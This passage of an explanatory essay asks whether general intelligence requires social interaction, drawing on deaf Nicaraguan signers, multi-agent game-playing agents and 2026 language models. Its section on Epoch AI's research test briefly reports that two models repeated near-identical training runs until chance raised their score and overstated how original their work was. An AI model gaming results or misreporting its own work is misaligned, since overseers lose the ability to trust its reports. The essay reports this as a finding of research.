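In the late 1970s, Nicaragua opened a centre for special education in Managua, which brought many homesigning children together for the first time. The teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, but in the schoolyard and on the bus the children combined their home gestures into a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language. Children who arrived about ten years later learned it from them in a richer form.

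The psychologist Jennie Pyers and her colleagues used this history to test whether the richer language improved people's thinking. Their study, *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* (2010), compares adults from the two groups, who had learned to sign at the same age. Only the later group had a consistent way to express left and right.

National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* describes the two tests. In one, Pyers hid a token in a corner of a small room with one red wall, then blindfolded the participant and spun them around. Remembering that the token was "left of the red wall" is enough to find it. In the other, she hid the token in a tabletop model of a room and rotated the model. The later signers did better on both tests, although the earlier signers were older and had signed for longer.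 Signers who marked left and right more consistently were better at finding the token after being spun.

Both groups had deaf friends and had gone to school, so a lack of company can't explain the gap. The researchers concluded that mature spatial thinking depends on learning particular kinds of spatial language. The comparison was not an experiment, and ten years of change at the school could have led to other differences between the groups. Still, the first group's mistakes fit the language explanation. Hearing children who get this task wrong usually pick the diagonally opposite corner, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. The first group made fewer mistakes than children did, but their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong corners. They also took a long time and said they found the task hard.

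This matters for general intelligence because finding a token in a corner is not a social skill. People learn the words for left and right from others but can then use them alone.

### Predicting what a mistaken person will do

A false-belief task tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who is wrong about the facts. In the version that Pyers and Ann Senghas used, a boy leaves the room and another boy moves his toy. According to Scientific American, participants finished the story by choosing a picture of the first boy looking in either the old place or the new one. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* reports that adults who had learned the early form of the sign language used few signs for mental states and failed the task. Some of them learned more of these signs over the next two years, and their scores improved.

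This result is harder to dismiss than a comparison between groups because the same people changed. Pyers and Senghas conclude that language contributes something beyond social experience. However, adults who learn new signs probably also spend more time with other signers, so language and social experience can't have been entirely separate.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners. They could tell what another person saw from across a table, and did about as well as signers and Spanish speakers at working out how an object looked from the other side. In another test, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, swapped the duck for a truck while the picture developed face down, and asked what the photograph would show. All four homesigners correctly chose the duck,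 so they could keep in mind a record that no longer matched reality.

To test understanding of other people's beliefs with as little language as possible, Gagne and Coppola first let participants make a mistake themselves. Each participant chose the plate with four biscuits as the best of three, then discovered that those four were fake. A newcomer arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. In a second version, participants discovered that a matchbox contained a key. No homesigner predicted the newcomer's mistake in either version. They expected the newcomer to act on what they themselves had just learned.

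Gagne and Coppola conclude that a lifetime of watching other people is no substitute for a shared language. The evidence is weaker than the homesigners' scores of zero suggest. Only three of the six first-generation signers passed the biscuit test, and one passed the matchbox test. Of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, four passed the biscuit test and three passed the matchbox test. If the homesigners had the same even chance as the other two groups on the biscuit test, all four would still fail it about one time in 16. Half the Spanish speakers failed it despite having a full language from birth, so the test must also require something else, perhaps a familiarity with tests that people get from school.

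Someone who fails a false-belief task may still have some idea of other people's beliefs. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* points out that toddlers who give the wrong answer often look towards the right place first, and that nobody had tracked the eyes of the deaf Nicaraguan adults to see whether they do the same.

### Company, language and what survives

The isolated monkeys mainly lost social skills. They could still learn simple tasks and had working short-term memory, but they had trouble with harder rules, and it is unclear whether this was due to a lack of company or of other stimulation. Neglect harmed children much more broadly, but the neglected children had some company, and they lacked other things besides attentive care.

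The homesigners had company and care but no shared language. They failed at exact numbers above three, and probably at predicting other people's mistakes. They could still rotate objects in their minds, estimate quantities, use money and work out what someone else could see. These abilities make it hard to argue that general intelligence depends on a shared language. But the homesigners had also spent their lives among people who used money and tools and were willing to show them how. Herrmann's imagined child outside any human culture would have none of that, and no study has examined a case close to that.

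Nicaraguan Sign Language is the strongest evidence here that interaction itself matters, because it seems to have taken a group to create it. Its first users were deaf children who had almost no language to inherit. While each child gestured only with hearing relatives, none of them produced a full language. Within a few years of meeting one another, they had the beginnings of one, and the next children to arrive improved it.

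## Hide-and-seek and capture the flag: agents that set each other problems

Researchers may not raise a child in isolation to see how its intelligence develops, but they can train an artificial agent alone or with any other agents they choose. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents by having them compete against one another in games, and some of them presented this as a route to broader intelligence. The systems are old by the standards of the field, but they are still useful evidence because their designers recorded what the agents played against, what they learned and, in some cases, whether the learning carried over to other tasks.

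### Running out of problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a one-player version of the board game Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this puzzle into real Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

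The researchers define intelligence as the ability to adapt to many complex environments. On that view, a lone learner becomes only as clever as its environments require, so someone has to keep building new ones, which is as slow as designing video games. They call this the "problem problem". Life on Earth did not have this problem, they argue, because every species is part of other species' environments. For example, early photosynthesising organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it.

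Agents in a game can do the same for one another through an autocurriculum, which involves two kinds of learning. A player has to choose a strategy, such as attacking or defending, and learn the sequence of movements that carries it out. When an opponent switches strategy, the best reply changes, and the player tries new things simply because the old ones have stopped winning. It then has new movements to learn.

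Cooperation can produce new problems too. Suppose people who fish the same lake agree to punish anyone who takes too much. Each of them would prefer that somebody else did the punishing, which is another social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one social dilemma generally creates the next.

Learning alone is less limiting than the Go example suggests. One-player Go is an easy puzzle, but a person can also do mathematics alone, and mathematics doesn't run out of problems. A solitary learner lacks someone or something to put the problems in a useful order.

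Leibo and colleagues also have doubts about their own proposal. When they consider whether autocurricula would supply enough variety, they answer "Perhaps not", because learners can cycle through the same few strategies forever, and because the same pressures act on animals that never developed anything like human technology. They suggest that humans escaped the cycle through an unusually long cultural memory. If so, people need solutions passed down from earlier generations as well as the problems that interaction creates.

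### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example of an autocurriculum, a hide-and-seek game built at OpenAI. Each game puts one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, drag an object, or lock it in place so that only their own team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 40 per cent, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

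After that, each hider receives a reward of 1 at every step if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents lose 10 points for going too far outside the arena, but they receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
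| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected locked ramps to be the last stage. Agents can ride a box only because of a quirk in the simulation, which lets them push themselves along even when their feet are off the ground. An agent that stands on a box and holds on to it therefore takes the box with it.

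A child who played 100 games a day would need more than 10,000 years to play 380 million. The researchers' standard set-up took 34 hours of computing just to reach the stage where agents locked the ramps. Training failed when each update to the agents used a quarter of the standard amount of experience or less.

The agents also needed more help from the designers than the word "autocurriculum" suggests. During training, one part of the system estimated future rewards from a view of the whole arena, including what the agents couldn't see. Without that full view, agents trained with the same amount of computing never learned to defend against ramps. Variety in the arena also mattered. One hider and one seeker went through all six stages in arenas with random walls, but only two stages when the researchers removed the walls.

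Baker and colleagues accept that their agents would probably not have gone beyond the sixth strategy, because the arena offers little else to do. This seriously limits the argument about the problem problem. The agents invented problems nobody had planned, but they could make them only out of the boxes, ramps and physics the designers supplied.

### How much carried over

To test whether agents that build shelters have learned something general about objects or only a routine for winning this game, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents previously trained with a form of curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in.

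| Task | Result of earlier hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Find the order in which four boxes will lock | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Build a shelter around an object | No better in the end than starting from scratch, and slightly slower |

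The last and most awkward result is that hundreds of millions of games spent building shelters gave the hiders no advantage when they had to build one for a different purpose. On the two building tasks, agents taken from the first stage, before any used tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. Memory did improve, and agents from the sixth stage were 20 per cent better than those from the first at returning to where they had started.

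The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the agents could reuse their way of perceiving the arena but not their skills, which were entangled with the rest of what they had learned. In any case, the experiment is good evidence that competition can produce elaborate behaviour but weak evidence that it produces general intelligence.

Unlike curiosity, competition gave agents a reason to use the boxes without designers having to decide in advance which kinds of novelty mattered. Curious agents moved the boxes a good deal when only the boxes' positions counted as new situations. When properties such as rotation and speed also counted, the agents could find novelty almost anywhere and moved the boxes much less.

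### Thirty agents playing capture the flag

A training run depends on settings that engineers usually choose beforehand, such as how strongly each new experience changes the network. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, automated this choice by training many networks in parallel, replacing the worse ones with copies of the better ones, and varying the copies' settings. They also used the method for translation and image generation, where the networks never interact. Population-based training is therefore not necessarily social, but it becomes social when the networks play one another.

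That was the case in a video game that Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used at DeepMind. Two teams each try to take the other's flag and carry it home while their own flag is safe at their base. A player can tag an opponent to send them back to their base. The agents saw only the screen and the game points, and they trained as a population of 30 in four repeating steps:

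1. Train: the program picks one agent at random and three others, favouring those of similar skill. They play two against two for five minutes on a randomly chosen map, and each learns from its own experience.
2. Rank: the results update each agent's Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If one team's combined rating is *d* points higher than the other's, its estimated chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 200 points gives a chance of about 76 per cent.
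3. Copy: the program periodically compares an agent with another from the population. If the ratings show that it is clearly weaker, it takes over the other's network, settings and internal rewards.
4. Vary: each setting and reward that the agent has copied has a 5 per cent chance of changing, usually by a fifth up or down. The agent then plays at least 1,000 games before it can change again.

The agents needed internal rewards because it is hard to tell from a single win or loss after five minutes which of several thousand actions helped. Agents that received only the final result learned nothing. Each agent in the population therefore had its own reward values for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and the values that led to wins spread through the population by copying. Early in training, the agents put a high value on picking up the opponents' flag. Later, that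 value fell and the reward for tagging opponents roughly doubled.

Each agent played about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play. The researchers then held tournaments with 40 people who had played similar games, on maps that neither side had seen. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people.

The agents had quicker reactions and better aim, tagging successfully on 80 per cent of attempts compared with 48 per cent for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents won less often but still more often than the human players, so aim was only part of their advantage.

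Two professional games testers did better by studying the agents. They practised on one fixed map for six hours, drew the agents' preferred routes and talked to each other to avoid them, and by the end they were winning consistently. On maps that changed every game, they won only a quarter of the time even after twelve hours. The agents had stopped learning by then, so they could not adapt to the testers' tactics. If general intelligence includes learning to handle new problems, this inability is a large gap.

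It is also hard to tell how much of the agents' skill came from training with a variety of other agents. Jaderberg and colleagues tested several versions of the system on a simpler game with two teammates and no opponents. An agent trained by self-play collected 9 flags per match, and one trained in a population collected 14. Letting the population evolve its internal rewards raised this to 23, and a network that worked on two timescales raised it to 37. Even the increase from 9 to 14 combines two effects, because the population supplied more varied partners and also tuned the settings.

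### Going round in circles

Self-play doesn't always lead to improvement, even when each new agent beats the last. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock switches to paper when it trains against itself. Training against paper leads to scissors, and training against scissors leads back to rock, so the fourth agent is identical to the first.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give the mathematics for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let φ(*v*, *w*) be agent *v*'s chance of beating agent *w*, minus one half. A game is transitive if every agent has a strength *f* such that

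φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)

In a transitive game, an agent that beats the latest opponent is also stronger than all the earlier ones, so self-play works. A game is cyclic if every agent's φ averages to zero over all possible opponents, so an advantage against some means a disadvantage against others. The researchers prove that every game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few real games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

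Cycles are most troublesome when players move at the same time or can't see everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that self-play provably converges in games like chess, where both players see the whole board, but can keep oscillating in games like poker. Cycles can still occur in practice in games where both players see the whole board. Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that found them among versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. They also point out that a learner may forget how to beat an old strategy, which can then come back and win.

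A varied population helps because the learner has to face old opponents as well as the newest one. Suppose the population contains rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so a newcomer trains against paper and learns scissors. In plain self-play, scissors would replace paper, but here it joins the others. The best mixture of the three now plays each a third of the time. No strategy can beat that mixture on average, so the population stops growing. In a more complicated game, a new strategy might still beat the mixture, and it would then join the population.

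The agents in a population have to differ in ways that affect who wins. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, adding a second agent that always plays scissors doesn't help. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore designed a version of the method in which agents become specialists by concentrating on their strengths and ignoring their weaknesses. They tested it on games about dividing limited resources, which have many cycles of strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. It did better than the standard population method, and both did far better than self-play.

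Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, relate a game's structure to the size of the population needed to learn it. They picture the game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles at each skill level. Learners need many different opponents where the top is wide, to avoid cycling through the same strategies. Only a few strategies are left near the narrow tip.

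The narrow tip is a separate problem. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that highly skilled players in two-player contests stop meeting anything new, so arms races of this kind eventually stagnate. Training a population can keep agents from circling through the same strategies, but it can't add strategic depth to the game. Population-based training also tends to reduce the variety it depends on, because it keeps replacing weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity as a limitation of their system.

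### Whether the other agents were essential

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go by playing only against itself, without human games. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program then explored how the game might continue and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network learned from the resulting games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, standard sequences of moves that human experts had worked out, and later abandoned some of them for new variations.

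Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same approach for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program it played. AlphaZero therefore relied much more on judgement and less on searching large numbers of positions.

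In Go, then, a learner can surpass human players without inherited knowledge or contact with anyone else. It needs an opponent, but only because Go has two sides. The same network chose the moves for both sides, so the opponent had no knowledge the learner lacked, but it provided a challenge that became harder as the learner improved.

Hide-and-seek is closer to this case than it looks, because every hider and seeker in the reported experiments ran the same network, though each saw and acted separately. When Baker and colleagues gave the agents separate networks, the agents still went through all six stages but needed more games.

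If a learner mainly needs a challenge that keeps pace with it, a program might be able to supply that by choosing tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, came close to this with XLand, a DeepMind system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent who is trying not to be seen. Combining such conditions gives a vast number of games.

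A given agent would learn nothing from most of these tasks, because they are too easy or too hard for it. The system therefore ran each proposed task ten times with the learner and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the learner rarely scored highly, the learner nearly always did better than the random player, and the random player did badly. As the learner improved, the tasks that passed this filter became harder. The researchers trained five generations of agents in this way. The best agent of each generation taught the next and joined the pool of opponents and partners.

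Replacing population-based training with a fixed set of eight agents reduced performance on the agents' weaker tasks by about 20 per cent. Removing the task filter reduced it by about 65 per cent. Both changes left the other players in place, so these figures don't show how much tasks matter compared with company. The filter also chose tasks partly by who else was in them, and from the third generation on it selected stronger opponents and more competitive games. Settling the question would require a version that trained entirely alone, which Stooke and colleagues did not report.

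In one of their techniques, an agent did take over an opponent's role. In the first two generations, an agent repeatedly earned one reward for reaching a goal and another for undoing it. The researchers describe this as a two-player contest in which the same agent plays both sides in turn. The technique made the agents explore much more, and without it and the task filter, a new agent learned nothing useful.

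XLand agents learned more broadly than the hide-and-seek agents. They scored at least some points on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never practised. After half an hour of extra training on a selection of new tasks, they reached about 77 per cent of the maximum conceivable score, while agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9 per cent. The hide-and-seek agents' earlier training had helped them only slightly in a similar comparison. The two experiments used different worlds and tests, so the contrast only suggests that varied tasks build general skill better than a long contest over one task.

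### How narrow the skills stayed

The XLand agents could handle a wide range of tasks, but only within XLand. Some of them could throw a slab against a ledge, freeze it in place and use it as a ramp, but they failed when a task required several ramps. They walked into chasms because no training world had contained a place they couldn't escape. They also needed extra training before they could lead a player who was following them onto a particular floor. None of the systems could read a sentence or plan a meal. AlphaZero's design worked for three games, but DeepMind trained it separately for each.

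These programs show that competition, including competition against oneself, can make simple learners produce complicated behaviour. None of them came near human-level general intelligence, so they don't test the claim that it needs other agents.

Later work outside language models has done little to change this. In the survival-game experiments of 2025, agents gained no significant advantage from training beside an expert. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still presents AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. The 2024 and 2025 examples of self-play in *Reinforcement Learning* all involve language models, which learn from a huge amount of human writing before they play against an opponent.

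## Language models: learning from human writing without company

In the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody answers it, corrects it or plays against it. This is nearly the reverse of how the hide-and-seek and capture the flag agents learned, with plenty of opponents but no access to anything people know. If learning from text this way lets a model solve many kinds of unfamiliar problem, then a general intelligence doesn't need company while it learns. Language models are the strongest test so far of the claim that social interaction is necessary, but the test is disputed because people had to write the text.

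### Where other agents could enter the training

Text prediction leaves no room for another agent to respond. For a passage of words *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ, training adjusts the model to reduce

*L* = −log *p*(*x*₁) − log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − … − log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total and a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. Somebody finished writing the passage before training began, so it stays the same however good the model gets, whereas an opponent would change tactics.

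This stage alone produces a fair amount of general ability. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point to two early models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which could converse on many subjects and adapt to new tasks after very few examples. If shown three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, such a model would usually translate the fourth.

Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model receives a problem, such as an equation to solve or a program to write, and produces several attempts. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the successful attempts. With a checker like this, the model learns without interacting with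 any other agent. But if the problem is a position in a game and the reward depends on an opponent's reply, the same method becomes multi-agent training.

So we can't tell from a company's mention of reinforcement learning whether a model trained with other agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits the model to years of work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Pre-training is the text-prediction stage, and alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. These categories could include a lot of multi-agent training or none, and some researchers use self-play as a later stage of training language models. We therefore can't assume that the most capable models of 2026 learned alone. Older and much weaker models like GPT-3 are clearer examples of learning alone.

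### What the models of 2026 can do

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of the computing used for ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The model mostly worked from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so the proofs did not come from long discussions with mathematicians. It made progress on only about one problem in eleven, but these were research problems. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

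ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, tests something less like what is found in books. The games have no stated rules or goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), so a player has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 per cent, according to figures from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

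The earlier GPT-6 Astra shows a similar gap. OpenAI gives its score as 99.9 per cent, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. Memory probably explains the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first, once it could keep its previous reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The model needed a record of its own work, which it could have without a teacher or a partner.

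Models have done much worse at inventing methods in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to devise a new technique for improving a language model after pre-training, and gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen this technique.

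On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and allowing for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent, which apparently came from older methods the model had copied. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and both described their work as more original than it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, similarly judges this slightly later model to be well below the company's human researchers and engineers at AI research.

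### Text as the product of social life

One could reply that language models have had plenty of company in written form. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that human cultural evolution produced the data used to train the most intelligent algorithms. They argue that before language, the energy that large brains need limited how far social competition could increase intelligence. Language relaxed that limit because a group could spread its knowledge over many people and pass it on in speech. A language model receives the results of this long process at once, including the exact counting that Nicaraguan homesigners did not develop even among friends and relatives.

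Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, take the reply further and deny that large models are intelligent agents at all. In their view, a large model is a technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated. Like writing, print and libraries, it makes that information available, and like markets and bureaucracies, it compresses and reorganises it. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and producers know into one number, which a shopper can act on without understanding how anyone makes the product. A large model likewise condenses a vast body of text into probabilities, losing some detail, and can then rearrange it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

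*AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement, calls it a category error to see these models as self-motivated agents in the making. If that is right, language models can't be a counterexample to the necessity claim because, like libraries, they aren't intelligences.

But the argument combines a claim about where a model's knowledge comes from with a claim about what the model can do. The first is plainly true, but it doesn't establish the second. Much of what an educated adult knows is also a compressed, imperfect version of what other people wrote and said, and the adult is still intelligent. Whether a system has general intelligence depends on how well it solves unfamiliar problems, and a cultural technology could solve them very well.

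The reply also considerably weakens the claim it is meant to defend, that intelligence needs social interaction. It makes interaction necessary somewhere in the history of the text, while the learner itself interacts with nobody. A developer who accepted the reply would have a reason to collect more writing, but no reason yet to train agents together.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues look to other agents for new data that a fixed collection of text can't supply. They write that "assimilation does not imply creation", so a model can absorb everything people have written and still add nothing to it. Once models consume text faster than people produce it, the supply of new human work limits what they can learn. Models can't easily fill the gap themselves, because a model trained on its own writing tends to lose the rarer kinds of sentence and idea, and the next model, trained on that narrower writing,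 loses more.

Reinforcement learning with a checker weakens this argument. The model still learns from its own writing, but the checker adds information the model didn't have about which attempts worked. In mathematics, this can be a proof checker, which is not another agent in any interesting sense. Critics and rivals may be harder to replace in the many areas where no program can check whether an answer is good, such as history or choosing what to research.

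### Transmitting and innovating

The claim that large models aren't intelligent agents rests largely on the distinction between passing on knowledge and producing it. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, had already called the models cultural technologies in a 2024 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. In the 2025 paper, Farrell and colleagues wrote that people and other animals build new models of a changing world, revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. Cultural technologies pass on the results, but "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". The researchers accepted that an artificial system could innovate one day, but thought that all existing systems were very far from it and that making large models bigger would not get them there.

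The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only pass on what mathematicians have already worked out. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a plane. With four points the answer is five pairs, from two equilateral triangles that share a side, but for large *n* the problem is extremely difficult. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported results in fields from group theory to cryptography. The model found the solutions using about $2,000 worth of computing at the company's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. Humans worked with it on the manuscripts, and it then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

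Many of these proofs probably recombine techniques from the literature, as a defender of the contrast could object. But so do most proofs by human mathematicians, and Farrell and colleagues themselves say that large models can reorganise information in novel ways. If a new combination that settles an open problem isn't innovation, people innovate much less than defenders of the contrast assume.

ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to build a new model of the world, because a player has to work out each game's rules from scratch. Farrell and colleagues expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were new or rare in their training data. That may still be true on average, but a score of 70 to 100 per cent on games without instructions shows that the weakness is no longer severe, at least in small artificial worlds.

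*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is the best test of how well models revise beliefs in light of evidence. It covers eight research problems typical of work at leading AI companies. The model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is always the same, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt using less than half as much computing. The estimated ratio was 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model was probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly.

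This result may differ from Epoch AI's because the tasks were different. TasteVal gives the model a research problem and someone to do the programming, while Epoch AI's models had to take a project from the first idea to a finished method. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models Epoch AI tested first.

Epoch AI's follow-up experiments weaken its result as evidence for Gopnik's contrast. The training data of two newer models probably included the paper describing the human technique. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the technique and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. If models were good at transmitting ideas and bad only at innovating, training on the paper should have been enough for them to match the original. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them.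 The comparison is also demanding because many human ideas fail, and it sets each model's single attempt against one that worked well enough to publish.

The contrast holds up best for designing new goals. People chose the 4,000 mathematical problems and wrote the research questions. Even in ARC-AGI-3, each game had a goal for the player to discover. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of a researcher's taste, but TasteVal doesn't measure it. None of these results shows whether a model, without human direction, would find a question worth years of other people's work.

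### Ratings and conversations

Language models do have some contact with living people. After pre-training, developers usually pay people to compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Farrell and colleagues say that tens of thousands of people do this rating. They consider the raters and the growing population of users a large part of what makes the systems work.

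Rating a language model's answers resembles teaching, because a person's judgement changes the learner. But most of the feedback the model receives comes from a network that predicts that judgement. Raters also see isolated answers, so they have little chance to follow one model's progress and adapt their teaching to it. In the Bucharest study, caregivers' sensitivity statistically explained part of the benefit of foster care, and ratings offer little comparable to that sensitivity.

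GPT-3 had general ability before anyone rated its answers. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, yet it could pick up new tasks from examples. So ratings can't be the source of that ability, although they made later models much more useful. We can't assume the same of the models of 2026, because nobody outside the companies knows how well those models would do without the ratings.

During a conversation, a user can correct a language model or suggest a better approach, and the model takes account of everything said so far. But while a child keeps some of what it learns from talking to an adult, a conversation doesn't change the model's internal numbers. The model starts the next conversation with no memory of the last one, unless the developer has since trained it on a record of that conversation or given it notes to consult.

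Users could therefore matter to a model's thinking without playing any part in its upbringing. Farrell and colleagues observe that even the newest reasoning models regularly begin from a dialogue with a person. In the October mathematics, though, that person's contribution was usually one prompt. (Whether a model makes up for missing company by simulating a conversation as it reasons is a separate matter.)

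### What the models refute

A limited general intelligence can develop without contact with others, unless reading counts as contact. GPT-3 is a clear example. It had no teacher, companion or opponent, yet it could take on tasks that its developers had not prepared it for. The much greater abilities of models in 2026 could depend on interaction with others during training, but showing this would require evidence that models lose those abilities when that interaction is removed. The known parts of their training give no particular reason to expect that result.

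These models don't refute the claim that intelligence requires inherited knowledge. People understandably find the claim convincing, since every one of the models began with more human writing than a person could read in a lifetime. But they represent only one way of building an intelligent machine. They show that inherited knowledge is enough to get a learner a long way, but leave open whether a learner could get as far without it.

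Language models also can't disprove the claim that general intelligence needs other agents to evolve. No rivals or partners shaped GPT-3, so a developer doesn't have to repeat that part of human history. But GPT-3 learned from the writing of people whose ancestors had been social for millions of years, and its abilities may depend on minds that could only have evolved that way.

### A system with no human data

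Testing the two surviving claims would require a system that became generally intelligent without learning from anything people had written, said or done. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is the nearest precedent, but its skill never extended beyond the game it had trained on. The new system would have to start in a rich simulated world, or perhaps with the axioms of mathematics and a proof checker, and acquire abilities that carried over to other kinds of problems. ARC-AGI-3 would be a reasonable first test, because a system could take it without knowing any language.

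What the system's success proved would depend on whether it trained with other agents. If it did, its success would show that inherited human knowledge isn't necessary, but other agents might still have been essential. Only a system that trained alone could show that neither is necessary. Even then, critics could say that people had passed on some of their knowledge by building the world and choosing the rewards. That objection would be strong if the designers had arranged a careful series of lessons, but weak if they had supplied little more than the world's physical laws.

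Failure would be much less informative, because it could mean that intelligence needs a culture to draw on, or only that the world was too simple, the algorithm too weak or the computing power insufficient. Developers also have little commercial reason to find out, since human text is already available and works so well.

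## Reasoning models that simulate a conversation

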